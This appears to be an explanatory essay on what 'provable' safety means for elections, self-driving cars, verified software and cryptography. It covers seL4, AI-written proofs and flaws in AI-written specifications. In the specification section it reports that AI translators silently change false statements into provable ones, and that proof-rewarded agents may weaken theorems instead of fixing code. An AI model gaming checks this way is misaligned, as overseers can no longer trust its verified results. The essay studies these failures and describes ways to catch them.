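# What "provable" safety can mean for real-world governance systems

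## What "provable" means when said of a governance system

A governance system is a set of rules, institutions and technical controls that people use to make decisions about something powerful and to restrain it. Examples include the laws, officials, ballot papers and counting machines of an election, and the licensing rules, inspectors and shutdown equipment around a nuclear reactor. Most plans for keeping advanced AI under control would also count. Engineers, officials and campaigners sometimes call such systems "provably" safe, secure or fair, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word, and some meanings leave much more room for failure than others.

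A mathematician, a statistician, a judge and the losing candidate could each ask for proof that the announced winner of an election is the candidate the voters chose, and each would be asking for something different.

In mathematics, a proof is a chain of deductions from stated axioms and definitions to a conclusion, called a theorem. Anyone who accepts the axioms and definitions and follows the steps has to accept the theorem, and no later observation can overturn it. But the theorem covers only the objects in the definitions. To prove anything about an election, somebody must first describe it as a mathematical object, such as a list of ballots with one name on each and a procedure that reads the list and prints a name. This description is a model, and it leaves out the fact that real ballots get smudged or lost unless the modeller includes it.

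The property to prove must also be precise. People want the right person to win, but that is too vague to prove. A specification is a precise statement of the property, such as "The procedure prints the name that occurs most often in the list." This one is incomplete because it omits what the procedure should print when two names tie for first.

The trusted base is everything that has to be right for the proof to apply but that nobody has proved. For a vote-counting program, it includes the chip, the operating system and the people who load the program onto the machines. Calling a component "trusted" means that the argument relies on it, whether or not it has earned that trust. In its explanatory notes on the Swiss rules for internet voting, the Swiss Federal Chancellery explains that the components labelled "trustworthy" are exactly the ones that most need protection, because the cryptography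 does not protect them. Its designers assume that these components behave correctly, so somebody else has to secure them by other means.

A guarantee is a claim that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold, either with certainty or up to a stated probability.

### Five meanings of the word

In its strictest use, "provable" means that there is a theorem about a model. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, supplied a good specimen. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and they called their set of driving rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The simplest rule concerns one car following another in a single lane. How large a gap must the rear car keep so that it can never run into the car in front? Suppose the front car brakes at the hardest rate the model allows, B. The rear car takes a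 time ρ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a, and then it brakes at a rate of at least b, which is gentler than B. With v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the gap has to exceed

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero, if d comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before its brakes act, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car. The proof turns on one observation. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, so the gap only shrinks until both cars stand still. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the very end, and it is enough to check those two moments.

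Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for response time, 2 metres per second squared for acceleration, and braking rates of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. Two cars travelling at 108 kilometres an hour then need a gap of about 70 metres. If the front car brakes at 10, the rear car needs about 81 metres, and a driver who kept 70 may crash even though the theorem still holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why cars can't simply assume the worst. With no limit on B, the front car's braking rate, every car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow. They want regulators to settle a reasonable value, which makes a premise of the theorem a matter of public policy. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later added a machine-checked proof for motion along the lane, in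 which a small program verifies every step.

Cryptographers usually offer a theorem that depends on an unproved assumption. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance on Electronic Voting* (2021), a consultation draft, requires two mathematical proofs that a voting protocol meets the requirements. The symbolic proof treats the encryption as perfect, while the cryptographic proof allows for an attacker who tries to break it. Both may rely on generally accepted assumptions such as the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is roughly the belief that nobody with realistic computing power can tell certain combinations of scrambled numbers from random ones. The limit on braking is a different kind of assumption, because people can measure how hard cars brake and know that some car will one day exceed the limit. The Diffie–Hellman assumption is a mathematical conjecture,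 and a single discovery could invalidate every proof that relies on it at once.

Statisticians use "provable" to mean that random sampling gives a bound on error. In a risk-limiting audit, officials inspect randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let the reported outcome stand if it is wrong. For California's 2018 primary for governor, with about seven million ballots, Appel and Stark (2020) calculate in *Evidence-Based Elections* that some 80 ballots would have been enough for a risk limit of 5%, provided the audit found no errors. This does not mean there would have been a 5% chance that the reported winner was wrong.

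In law and regulation, proving something means supplying evidence that satisfies an authority under a standard set beforehand. A Swiss canton, for example, needs permission for each ballot it runs online. One condition for permission, set out in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022), is that the system's design and operation "guarantee verifiable, secure and trustworthy electronic voting". For the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, examiners assessed the infrastructure and organisation of Swiss Post, the provider, against 124 criteria, partly through interviews. Such an examination produces a judgement about whether the evidence is good enough, not a theorem.

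Finally, "provable" can describe a claim that outsiders can check. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) says that an election's outcome should convince everyone, especially the losers. *End-to-end verifiability* (2015), a pamphlet for officials and the public, describes techniques that let individual voters check crucial parts of a result without trusting the software, the officials or the observers. In the Swiss scheme, voters receive a sheet of codes by post, typically one for each voting option, and check that the code on the screen matches the one on paper. Under the 2021 draft, an attacker who changes a vote must have at most a 0.1% chance of faking this confirmation.

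The voter still has to trust whoever generated and printed the codes, and at least one of four separately run control components. The Swiss Federal Chancellery says that no proof can confirm with absolute certainty that the system has processed every vote correctly, and that the code means little or nothing to a voter who doubts those conditions.

People also have to do the checking. In an experiment that Appel and Stark cite, touchscreen machines deliberately misprinted one vote on each paper ballot, and 7% of the voters noticed. If a hacked machine alters 5% of the votes in a contest and 7% of the affected voters notice and complain, about one voter in 285 complains and 4.65% of the votes remain altered. The complaints can't prove to anyone else that the machine cheated, because a voter may be mistaken or lying. This is why Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software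 Independence*, insist on distinguishing a verifiable system from a verified election.

### Hume's demonstrations, proofs and probabilities

The ambiguity is much older than computers. David Hume addressed it in the eighteenth century, in a footnote to *Of Probability*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. John Locke had divided all arguments into the demonstrative and the probable. Hume objected that this made it only probable that all men must die, or that the sun will rise tomorrow. To stay closer to ordinary speech, he proposed dividing arguments into demonstrations, proofs and probabilities, where proofs are "such arguments from experience as leave no room for doubt or opposition". We have proofs that fire burns and that water suffocates people, because they always have. But rhubarb has not always worked as a purge, nor opium as a sedative, so an argument about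 what the next dose will do can only be a probability.

Most of the modern senses fit Hume's scheme. Theorems are demonstrations. A risk-limiting audit yields a probability, and its reasoning is similar to Hume's own example of a die with a thousand faces, all but one alike. In both cases, the odds can be calculated because we know how the outcome is drawn. When an engineer says that experience has proved a type of valve, or a court finds a fact proved, the word is closer to Hume's middle category. Hume acknowledged that this category rests only on experience, which he admits in the earlier *Treatise* (Standard Ebooks edition) is our only assurance even that the sun will rise.

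For governance, this middle category is both the most useful and the easiest to abuse. Hume's examples are uniform because fire and water always behave the same way, but people who want to steal an election can study past elections and change their methods. A long run without detected fraud is real evidence of honest counting, but it does not make honest counting as certain as the fact that fire burns.

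### The announced winner

The claim that the announced winner is the one the voters chose breaks into smaller claims about the voting rule, the counting program, the ballots, their custody and the turnout. Different evidence bears on each.

The voting rule turns votes into a winner, and mathematicians can prove what a given rule does with every possible set of ballots. Suppose 40 voters put A first, 35 put B first and 25 put C first, and all of C's supporters prefer B to A. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, A is elected. If the last-placed candidate is eliminated and those ballots go to each voter's next choice, B wins by 60 to 40. A legislature has to decide which of these results counts as "what the voters chose".

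A machine-checked proof could in principle show that the counting program follows the rule on every input. Officials would still have to make sure, as Jamroga and colleagues point out, that every machine ran the verified version throughout the voting period. Appel and Stark are more pessimistic about the machines in use. They expect 100 to 1,000 bugs per million lines of code, in devices whose operating systems alone have tens of millions of lines. They propose not relying on the program at all. This property, usually called software independence, means that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. Paper ballots and a hand audit can provide it by checking a sample of the ballots instead of proving the code correct.

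An audit of paper ballots can be only as reliable as the marks on them. Marks made by hand at least record what the voters did, and there is evidence from experience that people and scanners can read them. In Minnesota's 2008 election for the US Senate, the state board could not interpret about one in 10,000 of the 2.4 million votes, and the scanners agreed with the hand recount to 99.99%. The results of the misprint experiment are not encouraging for ballots printed by a machine.

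Establishing custody takes the kind of evidence that a court weighs, such as whether the numbers on the seals matched the log, whether two staff members stayed with the boxes whenever the ballots were neither locked up nor under surveillance, and whether video of the storage room shows anyone going in. Checking turnout takes little more than subtraction, which any observer with the figures can repeat. A polling place should not return more ballots than there are signatures in its pollbook, the register that voters sign. That comparison can reveal extra ballots in the box but not whether the people who signed were entitled to vote, so officials also have to check registrations and, for postal votes, signatures.

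Strong evidence on one part does not make up for weak evidence on another. Appel and Stark warn that if the paper trail is untrustworthy, an audit could replace a correct result with a wrong one. The 5% risk limit is a true statement about a sample from the ballots in the boxes, but it does not cover the chance that somebody swapped a box. No one has a comparable figure for that chance, so no single number covers the whole claim about the winner. Jamroga and colleagues also ask whether "the system" includes pollworkers and auditors. A narrow boundary makes the system easier to prove things about but leaves more of the election outside the proof.

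### Self-driving cars and the dispute over the name

The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* prompted a small dispute over what "provable" means. It argues against the view that proof is useless for physical machines in messy human surroundings. The essay proposes running the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety on top of an operating-system kernel that provably lacks certain bugs, and using conventional engineering tests to measure how often the sensors fail. A neural network may do the driving, as long as simpler, proved code blocks any output that would break the rules.

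"Safe" here means only that the car never *causes* a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already rejected any stronger standard, because a car hemmed in on a busy highway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it, and it can only be sure of avoiding that position by staying in the car park. The essay at first claimed more than this, stating that if other cars kept to the law, cars following the rules would only *have* accidents when their sensors were wrong. Critics replied that slippery roads, misread road layouts and pedestrians could also lead to accidents. The essay was then revised to say "cause" instead of "have", with exceptions for pedestrians who jump out away from a crosswalk, for other illegal acts, and for acts of God such as lightning and meteors. The mathematics stayed the same, but each correction moved a type of crash that the original sentence had ruled out into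 the list of assumptions.

The remaining disagreement was about whether the narrower claim is worth having. The critics cared more about crashes than about blame, and a car that is not at fault can still kill someone. The author answered that a system able to rule out all harm would need control over everybody else on the road, and that society does not hold human drivers to that standard. That reply is fair, but it does not address the practical gap that Hasuo describes. Each rule covers one driving scenario, the number of scenarios is huge, and where no rule applies, the car relies on the unproved controller.

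One reader argued that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a proof would require the system to gauge perfectly what it does not know. This reader suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where mathematicians use "modulo" to mean "leaving aside", and measuring progress by how much the field shrinks those assumptions. The author liked the idea and retitled the essay. Another reader agreed but thought the phrase was too long to catch on, and preferred "guarantee", which people already use for both formal results and a shop's promise about its goods.

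"Guarantee" is the better word for everyday use, provided the assumptions are stated with it. But the guarantee is weaker for the cars than for goods from a shop. A shop that guarantees a kettle owes the customer something when the kettle fails. Hasuo explains that one of the first uses of the driving rules was to settle who is liable after a crash, and that a vehicle that has kept to the rules is not liable.

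## Machine-checked proofs of software, and the bugs found in proved systems

The counting program is the part of an election most like mathematics, because it takes in a list and returns numbers. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, and a very small vote counter can show how it works.

### A proof about a vote counter

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and every ballot carries an A, a B or an invalid mark. The program's state consists of three numbers, which all start at zero: i is the number of ballots read, a is the count for A, and b is the count for B. At each step the program reads the next ballot. It adds one to a if the mark is an A, adds one to b if the mark is a B, and changes neither if the mark is invalid. Then it adds one to i. It stops when i equals n, the number of ballots in the list.

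The specification is that when the program stops, a equals the number of ballots marked A and b equals the number marked B.

A tester could try the program on a few lists, or a few million. But with three possible marks per ballot there are 3^100 different lists of 100 ballots, or about 5 × 10^47, so nobody can try them all. A proof avoids the problem by means of an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The invariant here is:

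*a is the number of As among the first i ballots, and b is the number of Bs among the first i ballots.*

At the start, i is zero. The first zero ballots contain no As and no Bs, and a and b are both zero, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds after i ballots and the program reads one more. If that ballot is an A, both a and the number of As read so far go up by one, while b and the number of Bs stay the same. The same reasoning works for a B. An invalid ballot changes neither the counters nor the numbers they should match. So the invariant still holds after i + 1 ballots. Since it holds at zero, it holds at one, then at two, and so on to the end of the list. At that point i equals n, the first n ballots are the whole list, and the invariant is the same as the specification. The program is certain to reach the end because i rises by one at every step and n doesn't change.

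This form of argument, called mathematical induction, covers lists of every length. Most of the skill is in finding the right invariant. "The sum of a and b is never larger than i" also holds after every step, but it is useless here because a program that gave all the valid votes to B would satisfy it too.

To get a machine-checked proof, the author writes the program, the specification and the argument in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly called Coq) or Isabelle. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every inference, regardless of who or what produced the argument. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers this a good reason to have AI models write proofs, because if a model makes up nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

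The proof above has a weakness that a checker would not detect. It treats *a* as a whole number with no upper limit, but a computer stores numbers in a fixed space. A 16-bit counter can hold at most 65,535, and adding one more takes it back to zero, so a candidate with 65,536 votes would end up with none. Every step of the proof is valid, but its model of addition does not match the machine. If the model included the wrap-around, the step "and so does *a*" would fail at 65,535, and the checker would reject the proof until the author added a premise, such as that the list has at most 65,535 ballots.

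Anyone writing a real proof has to make the same choice. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. One function calculates how many numbers a range contains. The Lean copy uses versions of addition and subtraction that wrap around past 2^64, as the original arithmetic does, and every proof about the function assumes that the step between numbers is not zero.

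### What stays in the trusted base

Even with the arithmetic repaired, the proved counter would still have a trusted base. Besides the chip and the people who install the software, it would include:

- The kernel of the proof assistant, where a mistake could let a false theorem through.
- The definitions and the theorem statement. The checker confirms that the theorem follows from them, and people have to judge whether they are the right ones.
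- The compiler, which translates the program that people wrote into instructions for the processor, unless someone has proved the compiler or its output correct as well.
- The models of the processor and the operating system, which have to match the real ones.
- Everything that feeds the program or carries away its results, such as the scanner that turns paper into a list.

Some verification teams publish a list of what readers must trust alongside their theorem. The Ethereum Foundation did so for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computer ran a program correctly. The theorem shows that some of SP1's internal rules match the instructions of RISC-V, an openly published processor design. Readers have to trust the formal description of RISC-V, the tools that translated it and SP1's rules into Lean, and the theorem statements with all their hypotheses. If the proof had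 involved running a Lean program, they would also have had to trust Lean's runtime, the code that supports every Lean program as it runs.

Researchers can remove components from the trusted base by proving them correct. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the program it was given. The proof shows that the compiler translates each construct of the language correctly, then extends this result to whole programs by induction on their structure. According to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, the compiler takes up about 6,000 of CompCert's 42,000 lines of Coq. About 4,000 lines define what programs mean in the languages involved, and the remaining 32,000 are proof. The proof removes the compiler from the trusted base but adds those 4,000 lines of definitions, although people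 can at least read them, and they stay the same for every program compiled.

### seL4 and the cost of proof by hand

The standard example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what memory each program may access and when it may run. A mistake in the microkernel can undo every protection built on top of it.

The seL4 proofs link several descriptions of the same system. The most abstract is the specification, which defines how the kernel should respond to each request. One proof shows that the C code behaves as the specification describes and does nothing else. For some versions, another proof shows that the machine code does what the C code does, so the compiler need not be trusted. The technique resembles the argument about the vote counter. It matches states of the detailed description with states of the abstract one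 and shows that every detailed step preserves the match. Further theorems show that a program running on the kernel cannot, without authorisation, alter other programs' data, learn their secrets or interfere with their access to resources.

This work took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Donaldson puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and the whole proof development at some 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. When the team added one feature, a way for programs to reply to messages, updating the proofs took about another person-year.

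The seL4 project reports that nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification since the team finished the functional correctness proof in 2009, in more than 15 years of tests and use. This record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the whole kernel than it first appears. The theorem already rules out every such defect if its assumptions hold. The record adds some reassurance that the proof checker works and that the assumptions seldom fail in practice, though they sometimes do. Over the same period, the project found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the assumptions about hardware and compilers and the code that starts the machine. It also found bugs in versions the proof doesn't cover, such as the one that runs on several processor cores at once.

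The project still tests the verified code, partly to test the specification. If the kernel follows its specification but behaves in a way the developers did not expect, they know they specified something they did not want. The security theorems also depend on the system's configuration. If an engineer allows two supposedly isolated components to write to each other's memory, the integrity theorem no longer applies to those components.

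Few other teams attempted such proofs because of the effort involved. Donaldson, who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before turning to random testing, cites a study of seL4 and other large developments in which the size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement. Automatic tools save labour but have other limits. A model checker explores every state a system can reach, but ten components with ten states each can produce 10^10 combinations, and twenty can produce 10^20. Even with unlimited time, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it can reach a given state. With other tools, the programmer writes the invariants and an automatic solver fills in the steps. These tools are easier to use but fragile, because renaming a variable can make a working proof fail. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that this fragility worsened as their verified authorisation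 software, which decides who may do what, grew, until it delayed releases.

### Proofs by the million lines in 2026

AI models made proofs easier to write within about a year. Donaldson dates the jump in their ability to late 2025, when he used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a language he had never worked in.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem published a much larger demonstration in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They began with OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used open-source libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program enormous numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library. Fuzzing can only sample the possible strings, because there are more than 10^24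 strings of just ten bytes.

The team turned these fuzz tests, which check for crashes one input at a time, into theorems that rule out crashes on all inputs below a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, the compiled program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). Memory-safety errors include reading or writing outside the space set aside for some data, which attackers often exploit to take over a machine. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the proofs, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work took a few weeks.

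The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). For a program of 18,000 instructions, the proof takes about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. People don't need to read the proofs if the proof checker's kernel is sound, but someone still has to read the specifications.

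The theorems are about compiled code, so they rely on models of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system being accurate, but not on the compiler being correct. The programs have a fixed memory budget, run as a single thread, and include all their library code instead of loading it when they start. Most phones and laptops have other processors, and most large programs run many threads. The theorems don't rule out bugs that appear only when two threads access the same data or when the hardware malfunctions.

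The specification is also modest. A vote counter that awarded every ballot to A would pass, because it would never crash. This makes the results hard to compare with seL4, whose proof covers everything the kernel does. The team did prove stronger properties in a few cases. OpenNET describes a proof that the zlib compression library, as used in the Linux kernel, conforms to the published definition of its data format. The team also had Claude write an interpreter for part of the Python language and prove that it follows a formal description of Python. To check that description, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences turned out to be known oddities. This was the best available check because, as Andrews and Zhang point out, Python has no precise written definition and is in practice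 whatever CPython does.

The attempt to prove the libraries correct also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A proof attempt finds bugs because it gets stuck at the exact case where the property fails. Claude wrote fixes, but where it changed the code, the theorem applies only to the repaired version and doesn't cover anyone still running the old one. Claude found no proof for some entry points. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those too, along with the proofs that needed no code changes and the trusted components it had not yet released. It has invited outsiders to check the work.

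Three weeks later Google DeepMind applied similar methods to secrecy. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal down to the machine instructions. They say the proof is more than three million lines of Lean, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a figure of about 6.5 million.

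Cryptographers usually prove properties of a protocol on paper, treating it as a sequence of messages. A programmer can then make a mistake in the code and lose the protection. The Signal proofs are about the compiled code, so they cover mistakes of that kind. According to EconoTimes, the verified program is a harness, a small program built around Signal's library that opens a session between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs cover selected security properties of this harness, not the whole library.

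The division of labour may matter as much as the line count. According to Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, human experts decided what to prove, the agents did the proving, and people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. The work took four weeks. DeepMind also tested the method by taking two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed and putting them back into an isolated copy of the code. Both times the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered copy was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification rules out some insecure code, because an empty specification would have accepted the altered copies. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and both were of known kinds.

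### Where the bugs sat

How often do proved systems turn out to have bugs, and where? Two older studies looked into this in a systematic way.

Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler had mistranslated the program. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

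*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that store data across several cooperating computers. Their developers had proved each system correct. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and some made them return wrong answers to users.

A smaller and more recent case is lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean. A programmer tried to break it by fuzzing and reported the results on kirancodes.me. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the report's figures as 105 million runs, no memory errors in the application code, and two bugs elsewhere.

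Most of the bugs in these studies were in unproved code next to the proved part. Yang and colleagues found mistranslations in CompCert's front end, which prepares the source program for the verified stages and had no proof at the time. They found no errors in the verified middle part after about six years of processor time, although the other compilers had many errors there. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find any mistranslations in the development version of CompCert. Of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems, 11 were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and its users. The first lean-zip bug was in the module that opens archives, which no theorem covered, although the proofs did cover compression and decompression. The module read a size from the file and requested that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible,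 so a malicious file could crash the program.

A second group of bugs came from false assumptions in the trusted base. CompCert sometimes produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. Its model of the processor left out this limit because the developers expected the next tool in the chain to reject such instructions. It did, so the user got an error message instead of a wrong program. The second lean-zip bug was more serious. It was a buffer overflow in a Lean runtime function that allocates memory for arrays, so it also threatened other Lean programs.

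Bugs in the tools that check proofs are rarer, but Fonseca and colleagues found two. Such a bug can make a tool report success when it has proved nothing. Neither study found an error in the reasoning of a proof that a working checker had accepted. For the remaining three bugs in the distributed systems, the developers had proved that the code met its specification, but the specification was wrong or incomplete.

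Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the proved protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, although such errors are common even in mature systems without proofs. They studied only three research prototypes, and testers find only the bugs that their tests can trigger. Still, the evidence from compilers, kernels, distributed systems and a compression program consistently indicates that proof works in the parts of a system where people apply it, and that most of the remaining bugs are just outside those parts.

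Knowing this helps in deciding where to test. After their study, Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools aimed only at the edges that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. An attacker can use the same knowledge. Someone who wanted to corrupt a proved vote counter would look at the code that reads the scanner's files rather than the counting loop.

### When an AI model writes the specification

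The people who verified seL4 in 2009 wrote its specification, model and proof by hand, and their years of work on the proof kept them attentive to what it proved. An AI can now produce all three from a short prompt, but the proof checker examines only the proof, not whether the specification and model are correct.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence on how this goes wrong. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial reason to stress how much expertise verification still needs. But most of their figures come from other researchers.

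A model of a system can pass its checks without matching the system's code. SysMoBench, a set of tests for AI-written descriptions of real systems, reports an example involving etcd, a database that keeps identical copies of its data on several machines. The machines stay in agreement by following a published protocol called Raft. When asked to describe part of etcd, Claude returned essentially the description printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

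Another description, of a similar system called ZooKeeper, had a subtler fault. Servers in ZooKeeper also vote for a leader, and a server may change its vote. The real code keeps one entry per server, so a new vote replaces the old one. The AI-written description put all the votes into a set, so the old vote stayed alongside the new one. A theorem about that description would apply to an election that counts some servers twice. Across the leading AI models, the descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for conformance to the actual code.

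Even when a formal model matches the code well, the theorem proved about it can be meaningless. Cornish and colleagues (2026) built FaithformBench to measure whether AI models translate mathematical statements, including false ones, faithfully into formal language. One test used the deliberately false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45, since 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. Kimina, an AI model that specialises in such translations, turned the step into a Lean theorem but added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5 (the solution is about 1.46), so the resulting theorem is true only because its premise never holds.

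This detail makes the false claim provable. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is impossible, whatever Q is. From the premise that some natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, Lean will accept a proof that 3^(x+2) is 51, or 45, or a million. A specification for a vote counter could fail in the same way. "For every list in which A has both more votes and fewer votes than B, the program prints the right winner" is true of every program, because no such list exists. Someone could make this mistake by accident, since two contradictory premises can be many pages apart in a long specification.

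Cornish and colleagues found silent changes of this kind in every specially trained translator they tested, and the translators that did best on correct statements made these changes most often. A plausible explanation is that training on true theorems teaches an AI model to produce provable statements, which it can do with a false statement only by changing it. Tolmach and Klaus see a similar danger in AI agents that are rewarded for completing proofs, because weakening the theorem is often easier than fixing the program.

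They cite two more studies with similar results. In one, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well-formed, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original. In the other, AI models wrote specifications for programs in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some would have accepted wrong outputs, and some would have rejected correct ones. Other AI models that judged these specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

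Engineers have several ways to catch such errors, none of them complete. They can expose an impossible premise by asking for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses. Anyone who looked for a natural number x with 3^x = 5 would soon see the problem. To detect a specification that is too weak, they can break the program deliberately and check whether the proof still passes, which is close to what DeepMind did with the two old Signal bugs. For a model that no longer matches the code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code by fixed rules instead of asking an AI model to paraphrase it. A mistake in a rule then affects every program in the same way, and one correction fixes them all. Where that is too much work, engineers can run the model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

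Andrews and Zhang relied on this kind of comparison for their Lean copy of CPython. They tested each function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it, and a second AI agent then had to approve the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory. Anyone can reproduce the bugs, so confirming them doesn't require trusting the proofs. The theorems are less certain, because only testing connects the Lean copies to the C code, and the two could behave differently in a rare case that the tests missed.

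People who know what the system is for still have to read the specification. The vote counter's specification is only one sentence long, but it depends on what counts as a ballot "marked A". If a voter filled in both boxes and then crossed one out, election law has to determine whether the ballot counts for A, counts for B or is invalid, and someone who knows the law has to check that the programmers made the same decision.

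## Proofs that rest on assumptions in cryptography and official statistics

A machine-checked program for encrypting votes can meet its specification on every input and still fail to keep votes secret if someone finds a fast way to undo the encryption. Cryptographers usually can't rule that out, but they can often prove that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve for years. They call this "provable security" and the argument linking the attack to the problem a "reduction".

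### Rabin's reduction

*Digitalized Signatures and Public-key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) gives one of the earliest and simplest examples. The key's owner keeps two large prime numbers, p and q, secret and publishes only their product, n. In the simplest form of the scheme, a message is a number x smaller than n. To encrypt it, the sender squares x, divides by n and transmits the remainder. Someone who knows p and q can quickly recover x by finding square roots for each prime separately and combining them.

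Take p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77. The message 10 has the square 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. They form two pairs that each add up to 77: 10 with 67, and 32 with 45. (The recipient needs some extra mark to know which of the four the sender meant.)

Now suppose somebody builds a decryptor, a program that takes n and any such remainder and quickly returns one of the four roots. Its owner can use it to factor n:

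1. Pick a random x and compute the remainder of its square.
2. Give the decryptor the remainder but not x. It returns a root, y.
3. If y equals x or n − x, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, compute the greatest common divisor of n and the difference between x and y. The result is p or q.

With x = 10 and y = 45, the difference is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7.

Step 4 works because x² and y² leave the same remainder when divided by n, so n divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). Since y is neither x nor n − x, n divides neither bracket, so one prime must divide the first bracket and the other prime the second. Step 3 rarely causes much delay because the decryptor has no information about which of the four roots was the original x, so the root it returns has an even chance of coming from the other pair. The chance of failing 20 times in a row is below one in a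 million.

A fast decryptor would therefore give a fast way to factor, so if there is no fast way to factor, there is no fast decryptor. RSA is the better-known scheme that also uses a product of two primes. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that anyone who factors n can compute the RSA private key, but nobody has shown that breaking RSA requires factoring.

Rabin's theorem doesn't show that factoring is hard. According to *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026), the best general methods found so far are too slow for a 2,048-bit n, a commonly recommended size, but that doesn't rule out a faster one.

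The theorem also concerns recovering an unknown random number, but real messages are often easy to guess. If a voter encrypts either "A" or "B" this way, an eavesdropper can learn the vote without finding any square roots, by encrypting both letters and seeing which result matches the encrypted vote.

The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who can have the owner's computer decrypt any number. That attacker can use the computer as the decryptor in step 2 and recover the secret primes by following the four steps. The same steps therefore prove security against attackers without this access and provide an attack for those who have it. Practical signature schemes avoid this by first passing the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short scrambled number, so that the attacker can't choose the number whose root the owner reveals.

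### A false assumption, a wrong proof and a missing attacker

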